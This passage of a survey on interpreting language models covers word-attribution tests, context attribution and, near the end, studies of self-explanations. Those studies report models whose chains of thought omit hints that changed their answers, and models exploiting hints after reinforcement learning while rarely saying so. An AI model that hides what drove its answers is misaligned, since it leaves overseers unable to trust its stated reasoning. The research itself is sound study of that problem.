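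The tests also assume that words contribute independently, but in "not bad" the effect of each word depends on the other. Lyu and colleagues' most basic objection is that a removal test uses one explanation method to judge the others. It treats the effect of deleting a word as the word's true importance, which favors methods that resemble deletion over those that divide a total among the words, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values.

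One way to make the tests fairer is to train the model on incomplete texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of training in its definition of faithfulness, which requires both that the scores predict what happens when someone alters the input and that the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. Few existing models have been trained on texts with arbitrary words missing.

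*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) compared the scores from five attribution methods with random scores for the same texts. Comprehensiveness rated the methods' scores as more faithful than the random ones in 39% of cases, and sufficiency did so in 35%. A removal test on a single text therefore gives very little evidence of whether word scores are faithful. The figures don't mean that the tests tend to rate random scores higher, because ties counted as failures, and the versions of the tests used in the paper set negative results to zero, which makes ties more likely.

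Zhao and Aletras proposed a softer form of removal, which erases a random part of each token's vector in proportion to the token's score. This raised the figures to 53% and 46% and changed the ranking of methods. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, produced the scores most distinguishable from random ones under soft comprehensiveness, but was among the worst methods under ordinary comprehensiveness.

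### Shortcuts with a known answer

A test would be more convincing if the researchers already knew which words the model used. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this by planting shortcuts in the training data. They invented tokens that did not appear in the original texts, inserted them at random positions in copies of some texts, and labelled each copy according to its tokens. They added these copies to the original data, which made the dataset 20% larger, and trained a model on all of it.

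In the simplest version, one token indicates the label. In another, that token indicates the label only if a second special token is also present. In a third, the order of two tokens determines the label, and neither token indicates it alone. For both two-token versions, the researchers also added one of the tokens alone to some of the original texts and left the labels unchanged. The two-token versions are closer to a real shortcut like "7/10", where neither number means much without the other.

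Two checks showed that the models had learned the shortcuts. They labelled at least 99.7% of new texts with planted tokens correctly, whereas models trained only on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing. An attribution method should therefore give the planted tokens the highest scores. For IMDb reviews, the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top was:

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
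|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Gradient length is the size of each token's gradient vector, ignoring its direction. Other researchers had dismissed it because it can't show whether a word counts for or against a label, but it was by far the best method for finding shortcuts in BERT. For the LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, it was the worst of the four methods on ordered pairs, where it typically found only one of the two tokens.

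Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient vector, instead of taking its length, cut the share to between 0.34 and 0.46. The integrated gradients results in the table use a baseline of mask or unknown-word tokens. With the usual baseline of zeros, BERT's results fell to 0.59 and 0.50, the same as for gradient times input, the method that integrated gradients was meant to improve on. LIME needed about 1,000 altered copies of a text to work well. For BERT, replacing words with the unknown-word token usually worked better than replacing them with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is because the mask token doesn't appear when BERT is trained on the classification task.

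These are the most informative tests of word scores so far, because the right answer doesn't depend on deleting words. But a planted token that always determines the label is a much clearer signal than most of what a model learns from real text. As Lyu and colleagues point out, failing such a test casts serious doubt on a method, but a method that passes may still fail on ordinary texts. The experiments also cover only two kinds of classifier, both much smaller than current language models.

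### Different methods, different words

Bastings and colleagues compared word scores for one sentence from a film review. Gradient length gave the name "eastwood" the highest score, LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected the classifier of reacting to actors' names would have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

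In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists about disagreements between explanation methods. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, since the methods use different scales. They cared about which features scored highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

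The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ words that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A)\cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only the words that hold the same position in both lists. If one method ranks "not", "bad", "plot" and another ranks "bad", "not", "acting", feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0.

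One study compared six methods on an LSTM that sorted news sentences by topic, using the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This overstates the disagreement, because two lists with the same words shifted by one place also score 0. Other measures showed less conflict. Plain gradients and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words. The rank correlation with other methods was 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME and 0.2 to 0.4 for Kernel SHAP.

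Some disagreement is harmless, because methods such as deletion and Shapley values measure different things. But users rarely choose a method for what it measures. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations of predictions from a model of criminal reoffending and asked which they would rely on. By their count, 86% of the responses either applied an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to decide. Kernel SHAP was a popular choice, although the study did not show that it was more accurate.

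*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This spares users from having to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Keeping the same amount of text

For models that generate text, researchers have extended the soft removal test to compare the probabilities of every possible next token. The program keeps each input token with a probability equal to its score, which must lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise replaces its vector with zeros. It then measures the distance between the model's predictions for the original and the altered text. If $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ is that distance, $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when the program removes high-scoring tokens instead, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when it removes everything, the two measures are

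$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Soft-NS corresponds to sufficiency and Soft-NC to comprehensiveness, and high scores are good on both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in this test. A method whose scores are high on average keeps more of the text, which keeps the model closer to its original prediction. On IMDb reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, integrated gradients kept 18, and another method kept only 8. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, better than the best established method's 0.089.

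Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 keep 1.6 of four words on average. Squaring them gives 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, which keep 0.88 words on average and rank the words in the same order. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarised each curve by the area under it. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

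They tested raw attention from the last layer, DeepLIFT, gradient times input, integrated gradients and saliency, which uses plain gradients. Value zeroing blanks out one token's representation at a time, and ReAGent swaps words for likely replacements from a second model. The last method, Grad-ELLM, is their own and combines gradients with attention. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and, without ReAGent, Llama-3.1-70B. Averaged over three classification and two text-generation datasets, the results for the 70B model were:

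| Method | π-Soft-NC | π-Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.420 | 0.593 |
| Attention | 0.416 | 0.619 |
| Saliency | 0.385 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 0.378 | 0.593 |
| Random scores | 0.377 | 0.510 |
| Gradient times input | 0.372 | 0.595 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.370 | 0.590 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.366 | 0.601 |

Grad-ELLM also had the highest average π-Soft-NC on both smaller models, but this is weak evidence in its favor. Huang and Chan ranked it with the same measures they had used to choose how many layers it uses for each dataset and model. On one of the smaller models, it averaged 0.520 and DeepLIFT averaged 0.517. On the other, its lead came from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores were several times higher than elsewhere. Without that dataset, value zeroing and attention would have come first. No method led consistently on π-Soft-NS.

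More importantly, random scores beat three established methods on π-Soft-NC with the 70B model, and at least two with each of the smaller models. In general, real scores were better than random ones only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need more context to work. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't solve the older problem that masked vectors are unlike ordinary text.

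### What the scores cannot tell

Better experiments would not remove every difficulty. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large group of methods can't reliably answer some of the questions people ask of them. The theorems concern methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the property that integrated gradients has, except that the baseline may now be an average over several inputs $\mu$:

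$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

Linearity applies to models that are just a sum of functions, one for each feature. In such a model, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

Even in a model with one feature, a score that satisfies completeness may not show whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output. Suppose the model outputs 0 at the baseline value of 0 and outputs 1 at the feature's actual value of 1. Completeness then requires a score of 1. If the function between these points is a straight line, raising the feature raises the output. But the function could also climb to 2 at the halfway point and then fall, passing through 1 at the feature's actual value. Raising the feature would then lower the output, and the score would still be 1. Linearity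 extends the argument to models with many features, because each feature in a sum gets the score it would get alone.

The general theorem covers any rule for deciding from the scores between two ways the model might behave near an input, such as rising or falling. Let specificity be the rate at which the rule is sure to recognise the first behaviour, whichever model it meets, and sensitivity the same rate for the second. Then

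$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1. The proof requires only that the possible models include functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks do, and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to two practical tasks. Recourse means finding out which way to change a feature to get a better result, for instance in a loan application. Spotting a spurious feature means finding out whether the output depends on something that should not affect it, like a watermark on an X-ray. Integrated gradients and SHAP are not guaranteed to do better than chance at either task. The failures also occur in models that are not contrived. In a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, the score had the wrong sign for at least a quarter. In experiments with neural networks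 on five tabular and three image datasets, both methods performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

The remedy they propose is to state the question precisely and put it to the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, one changes it many times and runs the model each time. If the output can't change faster than some rate $L$, and one is looking for an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, then $n$ random trials never raise a false alarm and detect the effect with probability

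$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

If the fraction is 0.1, for example, 22 trials are enough for a 90% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark.

The theorems apply only to scores that are complete and linear, which excludes deletion scores, LIME and plain gradients. Shapley values are covered, but they still divide a total correctly. The theorems also concern all possible models, and a particular trained model may be simple enough for the scores to work. The experiments included no text, and the proof assumes features that can take many values, whereas a word is usually either present or absent. But the same kind of mistake is easy to make with words, for instance by taking the Shapley value of 0 for "bad" in "not bad" to mean that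 the word has no effect. To find out whether the label depends on the rating, one can change "7/10" to "4/10" and run the classifier again, which is the kind of direct query Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Word scores remain useful for suggesting which edits to try.

### Classifying from an extract

Another response is to build a classifier that can use only the words it highlights. In a select-then-predict model, a selector reads the whole text and extracts part of it, and a classifier then labels the text from the extract alone. DeYoung and colleagues consider these models faithful by construction, so they didn't run the removal tests on them.

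There are two common ways to train such a model. In a pipeline, people mark the relevant passages, the selector learns to find them, and the classifier learns separately to label them. In the other design, which DeYoung and colleagues take from Lei and colleagues, both parts learn together, and training rewards the selector when its extract leads to the right label. The second design doesn't need people to mark passages, but training sometimes failed on longer or harder tasks.

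The loss in accuracy from using extracts varies by task. On film reviews, the jointly trained model reached an F1 score of 0.92 and a BERT pipeline 0.86, against 0.97 for a model that read the full text. On a task of checking claims against documents, the pipeline scored 0.88 and the full-text model 0.87. Extracts seem to work well when the evidence is in a sentence or two, and less well when it is spread over a whole review.

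The main objection is that the selector remains unexplained. If it passes on only "7/10", the user knows that the classifier did not receive the praise for the cast, but not why the selector, which had the whole review, chose the rating. The selector might even have classified the review as positive from the praise, then picked an extract that leads the classifier to the same label. If the two parts are trained together, they could in principle develop a code in which the selector passes on a comma for "positive" and a full stop for "negative". DeYoung and colleagues note that their claim of faithfulness assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a reason to prefer the pipeline. Even in a pipeline, the extract shows only which words reached the classifier, not how words such as "not bad" produced the label.

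## Attribution for long prompts and generated answers

Someone who gives a model ten documents and a question may want to know which documents the answer came from. Researchers call this task context attribution. It uses the same ideas as scoring the words of a film review, but the prompt can have thousands of tokens and the answer hundreds.

### One number for a whole answer

Most methods explain the log-probability of the answer that the model gave. The program keeps that answer fixed, removes part of the prompt, and has the model score the same tokens again:

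$$f(S)=\log \Pr(\text{answer}\mid S)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log \Pr(w_k\mid S,\,w_{<k})$$

Here $S$ is the set of prompt units that remain, and $w_1,\dots,w_m$ are the tokens of the answer. Suppose an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so that $f$ is −1.02. If removing a document lowers only the second probability, to 0.1, $f$ falls to −3.10, and the document's deletion score is 2.08. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) divides the sum by the number of tokens, which makes answers of different lengths easier to compare.

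Keeping the answer fixed saves a lot of computation, because a model can score a finished answer in one run but needs a run per token to write a new one. But $f$ then depends on the exact wording. If, without some document, the model would have written "over 400 degrees" instead of "above 400 degrees", that document gets a high score for a trivial difference. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, argue for also testing whether the answer stays correct. That requires questions with known answers, which users rarely have.

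Language models usually sample their tokens, so the same prompt may produce different answers with different explanations. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, suggest explaining the whole distribution over possible tokens instead of only the sampled token. They also note that some tokens, such as many function words, are hardly worth explaining. A user can exclude these by restricting the sum to the part of the answer that matters, such as a name or a figure.

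The choice of input units largely determines how many times the model must run. Deletion scores take 2,001 runs for a prompt of 2,000 tokens, but only 81 if the program splits it into 80 sentences. Kang and colleagues use words for film reviews, sentences for questions about Wikipedia articles, and whole documents for search results. Removing a whole sentence also leaves text that reads more naturally than removing a word does, but the score can't show which figure in the sentence mattered.

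### A short formula for the sources

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits a linear surrogate, much as LIME does, with sources in place of words. From versions of the prompt with random sources missing, it finds the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{S}\Bigl(f(S)-w_0-\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. The last term penalises every weight that isn't zero, so sources with little effect drop out of the formula and the user gets a short list. Statisticians call this kind of fit the LASSO. If only a few sources matter, it can need far fewer runs than there are sources.

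Trinh and colleagues compared ContextCite with three other methods. One measure was how well the scores predicted the relative effects of removing different sets of sources, where 1 is perfect. With Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), ContextCite scored between 0.87 and 0.97 on three datasets, and AttriBoT, which approximates deletion scores, scored between 0.76 and 0.88. This measure favours ContextCite, though, because it is close to what ContextCite's formula optimises. AttriBoT did better on another measure, the fall in log-probability after removing the top source, with Qwen 3 (8 billion parameters) on all three datasets.

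Like LIME's formula for "not bad", this one can't express combinations. It goes wrong when a question needs two documents, such as one that names a film's director and another that gives the director's birthplace, and when two documents contain the same fact.

### Interactions

An interaction is the part of a group's effect that its smaller groups don't explain. For two units,

$$I_{ij}=f(\{i,j\})-f(\{i\})-f(\{j\})+f(\varnothing)$$

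For "not bad", the interaction is 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4, the amount the combination adds beyond the two words' separate effects. For two documents with the same fact, either of which would raise $f$ by 3 on its own, the interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 = −3.

Redundancy of this kind is common in long prompts. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen 3 (32 billion parameters) six passages with each question. Keeping only the passage that a method ranked first preserved 56% to 86% of the accuracy gained from all six, depending on the method. Removing that passage lost only 5% to 25% of the gain, because the others could largely replace it.

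Measuring every interaction is impossible for long inputs. A prompt of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. According to Kang and colleagues, methods that go through all the groups become impractical at about 20 units.

SPEX avoids this by assuming that only a few interactions are large and that these involve few units. It works with Fourier coefficients, which are another way of writing the table of values. There is one coefficient for each group of units $T$:

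$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}f(S),\qquad f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

The first formula turns values into coefficients, and the second reverses the conversion. For "not bad", the coefficients are −0.5 for the empty group, −0.5 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1 for the pair. A negative coefficient for a single word means that keeping the word raises the score on average.

An explanation keeps the large coefficients and drops the rest. To check how much this loses, one compares its predictions $\hat f$ with the model's actual values:

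$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S(\hat f(S)-f(S))^2}{\sum_S(f(S)-\bar f)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average value. An $R^2$ of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. Without the pair's coefficient, the predictions for "not bad" are wrong by 1 on all four versions, so $R^2$ is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Adding the coefficient raises it to 1. Kang and colleagues give a similar example, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods without interactions give "never" and "fails" separate favourable scores, although masking "never" turns the prediction negative.

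### Finding the large interactions

SPEX uses masks that let it measure only sums of coefficients. Since most coefficients are close to zero, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient. The program then varies the masks in a pattern taken from an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver repair a garbled message. Each variation either flips the sign of the large coefficient or leaves it unchanged, depending on which units are in that coefficient's group, so the sequence of signs identifies the group. The program subtracts the coefficients it has found from the other sums and repeats the search.

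With the settings that Kang and colleagues used, the number of runs is roughly $3{,}840\,\log n$ for $n$ units. Going from 100 units to 1,000 raises it by only half, but 100 units already require about 20,000 runs for interactions of up to five units. That many runs are rarely practical for one answer from a large model.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten. They observed that when a group of units has a large interaction, the smaller groups within it usually do too. For the largest interactions in film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one unit from them were also among the largest. A search can therefore start from single units and build up to larger groups.

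ProxySPEX begins with random masks that keep or remove each unit with equal probability, and runs the language model on each masked version. It then fits gradient boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors of the ones before. For "not bad", a tree would split first on "not", which raises the score by 1 on average, and then on "bad", whose effect differs between the two branches. ProxySPEX can calculate the Fourier coefficients of the finished trees without running the language model again. It keeps only the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough to preserve the quality of the fit. Finally, it may re-estimate these coefficients from the original runs if that lowers the error on held-out masked versions.

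Trees can miss an interaction if none of the units involved has an effect on average, because nothing then guides the first split to them. The 80% figure suggests this is uncommon in the texts tested.

Kang and colleagues report that SPEX reconstructs outputs up to 20% better than methods that don't model interactions. ProxySPEX improved on the LASSO by about 15% to 25%. The tests included film reviews of 256 to 512 words and questions that Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) answered about Wikipedia articles of 64 to 128 sentences. ProxySPEX kept improving with more runs, while the LASSO levelled off. With the same limited number of runs, SPEX was mostly no better than the LASSO.

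These figures apply to prompts with about half their units missing. A random mask of 100 sentences nearly always keeps between 35 and 65 of them, so the full prompt is unlike anything the surrogate was fitted to. A high $R^2$ is good evidence that the interactions are real, but weaker evidence about the effect of removing one sentence from the full prompt.

### Curvature and the cost of long texts

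Hessian-based attribution tries to improve on gradients for single tokens. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes as the input changes. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score the influence of token $i$ on a target token as

$$\text{score}_i=M_i\,(0.5\,C_i+0.5\,D_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention that reaches the target through all layers. $C_i$ estimates the curvature of the target's log-probability as the token's vector changes. $D_i$ is the change in the model's predicted distribution when the program masks the token. For an answer with several tokens, the method adds up the scores for each target, so the computation grows with the length of the answer.

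The curvature term uses only the second derivatives within one token's vector, so it doesn't measure interactions between tokens. In the function $-a-2b+4ab$ for "not bad", the interaction appears only in the mixed derivative of $a$ and $b$, and the curvature for each word alone is zero.

Computing the Hessian is expensive, so Pramanik and colleagues tested shortcuts on texts of 2,048 tokens. One splits the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens. Another also replaces the Hessian with a simpler approximation. Faithfulness here is the average fall in the target's probability as the program deletes tokens in order of their scores:

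| Version | Seconds per 1,000 texts | Faithfulness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1,230 | 0.58 |
| Windows | 690 | 0.54 |
| Windows and approximate Hessian | 580 | 0.55 |

Using windows nearly halves the time for a small loss, but it can miss a dependence between distant parts of a text, which is often the reason for using a long prompt. The timings are hard to reconcile with the description of the method. Masking each of 2,048 tokens separately should take more than a minute per text on the chip used, even for the smallest model, but the table implies 1.2 seconds.

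HETA beat nine other methods by wide margins, but the evidence is weaker than the margins suggest. Pramanik and colleagues used the soft removal tests without correcting for how much text each method keeps. Huang and Chan showed that, without this correction, the tests can reward a method simply for giving high scores. Another test measured the share of the total score on relevant passages minus the share on irrelevant ones. That difference can't exceed 1, but the reported values for HETA are between 4.25 and 5.10.

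### Deletion scores without a run for every unit

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026), Liaw, Mehta and colleagues proved that, under one assumption, an algorithm can estimate all the deletion scores with a number of runs that doesn't depend on the length of the prompt.

They let each unit fade out gradually. The number $w_i$ runs from 0, where unit $i$ is fully present, to 1, where no other token can attend to it. The answer's log-probability is then a smooth function of these numbers, which one can expand around the full prompt:

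$$\phi(w)=\phi(0)+\sum_i b_i w_i+\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}w_iw_j+\dots$$

Removing only unit $i$ means setting $w_i=1$ and all the others to 0, which gives $\phi(0)+b_i+A_{ii}+\dots$. One forward pass and one backward pass give every $b_i$. The difficulty is finding all the $A_{ii}$ without computing them one by one.

The algorithm does this with random numbers. Let $g$ be a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A modified backward run gives the product $Ag$ for all units at once, and

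$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[g_i\,(Ag)_i\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_j A_{ij}\,g_i g_j\Bigr]=A_{ii}$$

since the terms with $j\neq i$ average out to zero. A single draw is noisy, so the algorithm averages several. It then removes the units with the noisiest estimates one by one and measures their effects exactly. Complex random numbers extend the method to terms of third order and above.

The proof assumes that the model is stable. If $T^{(r)}$ contains all the coefficients of order $r$ and $\|T^{(r)}\|$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, then for every $B>0$

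$$\|T^{(r)}\|\le\frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

where $\alpha(B)$ must not grow with the length of the prompt. This means that complicated interactions fade quickly and that only a limited number of units can have large effects. It is plausible for a question whose answer is in one document. It seems less safe for a summary that draws on every page of a long report.

For a stable model, the number of runs needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$. Liaw and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm that gets the same kinds of information from the model can do fundamentally better, though one that analyzes the network's internal computation might.

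The result is still far from practical use. With the constants in the proof, an error of 0.01 (in units of $\alpha(4)$) with 99% confidence takes more than 110,000 runs, so the guarantee saves no runs on prompts with fewer units than that. Such constants often overstate the number of runs needed, and the trial used only eight random draws. It tested Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) on a single prompt, with 12 short paragraphs and a question about the colour of a coating. The researchers measured the effect of the one paragraph that contained the answer exactly and estimated the effects of the other paragraphs, which were all irrelevant. The size of the coefficients fell over the four orders they examined, as stability requires. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that removing the 12 paragraphs one by one may be faster.

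The method also needs access to the model's internals, and it inherits the trouble that deletion scores have with redundant sources.

### Reasoning steps between prompt and answer

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can hide the influence of the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "Ana has 3 boxes", "Each box holds 4 pens" and "She gives away 5 pens". The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". If a program removes the first sentence but keeps "3 × 4 = 12", the model can still copy the 12 from that step. The final line then seems to depend only on the third sentence.

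Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, recover the missing influence by also scoring the generated text as an input. Their method, CAGE, can apply any attribution method to each generated token or sentence, with all the text before it as the input. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so the influences on each token or sentence add up to 1. These scores form a graph with arrows from earlier pieces of text to later ones.

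In the example, the first step might depend equally on the first two sentences, with 0.5 each. The second step might depend on the first step with 0.6 and on the third sentence with 0.4. Multiplying along the arrows gives the first two sentences 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 each, and the third keeps 0.4. If $A$ is the table of direct influences, the total over all paths is

$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms because arrows only point forwards.

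Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, using four Llama and Qwen models and five attribution methods. They measured the fraction of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the influence. The graph raised this fraction by 40% on average, with improvements in 17 of 20 comparisons. It helped most with simple deletion, where the fraction for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) rose from 0.26 to 0.44. This measure favors methods that spread influence evenly, so the deletion tests are a useful second check. The average gains in those tests were smaller, at 16% for arithmetic and 11% for two other tasks.

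Setting negative scores to zero removes from the explanation any sentence that made the answer less likely, but Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the results worse. Forcing the influences to add up to 1 attributes the whole answer to the prompt, even if the model would have written the same thing without it.

### When the model knew the answer anyway

If a prompt includes a document that names the capital of France, removing the document will barely change the probability of "Paris", so its deletion score is close to zero even though it supports the answer. A low score can therefore mean either that a source is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content in training. Trinh and colleagues warn that a system that discards low-scoring sources could remove the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

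They tested this by fine-tuning three models on a collection of texts about cybersecurity. They then asked the models questions with six passages each, three from that collection and three from texts the models had not been trained on. Four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning. The overlap between the two rankings, where 1 means identical, was only 0.34 to 0.56. Scores from the three methods that measure changes in the answer's probability, including ContextCite, mostly fell, while scores from TokenShapley, which compares internal vectors, changed little.

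Trinh and colleagues treat the changed rankings as a failure because they hold that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. That is reasonable if the score is meant to identify supporting evidence. But if it is meant to measure how much the answer depended on the passage, a lower score is correct, because a model that has learned the content depends less on the passage. Some of the change may also come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the new knowledge.

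They also tested whether the scores could show which passages contained material from the fine-tuning. The methods were right about half the time, roughly the same as guessing, and the best result was 52%. None of the methods was designed for this, so the researchers had to add their own rules for turning scores into labels. Still, the result shows that there is no simple way to tell from the scores where a model's knowledge came from.

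Computing the probability of the same answer with no documents in the prompt takes one extra run and helps in interpreting the attribution scores. If the answer is nearly as probable without the documents, low scores are only weak evidence that the documents don't support it.

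## Explanations that models write about themselves

An alternative to scoring the input is to ask the model why it gave its answer. A self-explanation is an explanation in words that a model writes about its own output. Getting one requires no access to the model's internals, and it can express things that a list of word scores can't, for example that "not" and "bad" matter only together.

Suppose a model labels a film review that praises the cast and ends with "7/10" as positive. The model might then write that the praise shows a favourable opinion, which is a reason given after the answer. It might instead write out its reasoning before the label, which is called a chain of thought. Or it might change the score to "4/10" and state that it would have labelled this version negative, which is a self-written counterfactual.

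A reason written after the answer can't influence it, so *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) classes explanations that follow a prediction as post hoc. A chain of thought can influence the answer, but the model still has the whole prompt available when it writes the answer, so the answer can also depend on things that the chain of thought leaves out. Self-written counterfactuals, in which the model edits a text to change its label, are the easiest to check, because one can give the edited text to the model and see whether the label changes.

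### Influences that the text leaves out

Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They pushed models towards particular answers by adding features to the prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the answers in worked examples. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these features changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their chains of thought.

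In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example inspired by that work. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, and described the skills and character of each. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited the candidates' traits, skills and ages but never their gender, so someone who read only one of them would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

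*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested models trained to write long chains of thought. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a supposed expert's opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The chains that omitted the hint were longer than the others, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their chains of thought still mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

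Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions and more explicit hints. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chains of thought acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was also higher for hints that came from a stolen answer key (79.4%) than for hints claiming that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%).

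These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgment account for the difference. How the chains are judged also matters. For hints from a supposed expert, a procedure that first searched for keywords counted 97.3% of the chains as acknowledging the hint, while a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint counted 53.9%.

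A user who reads only the final answer learns even less. Young's keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found one in 93% of the chains of thought and in none of the final answers. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised, but a final answer may omit the hint simply because it omits most of the reasoning.

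### Whether an omission makes an explanation false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a missing hint may only mean that an explanation is incomplete. A model's computation involves a huge number of quantities at once, too many to describe in a few sentences.

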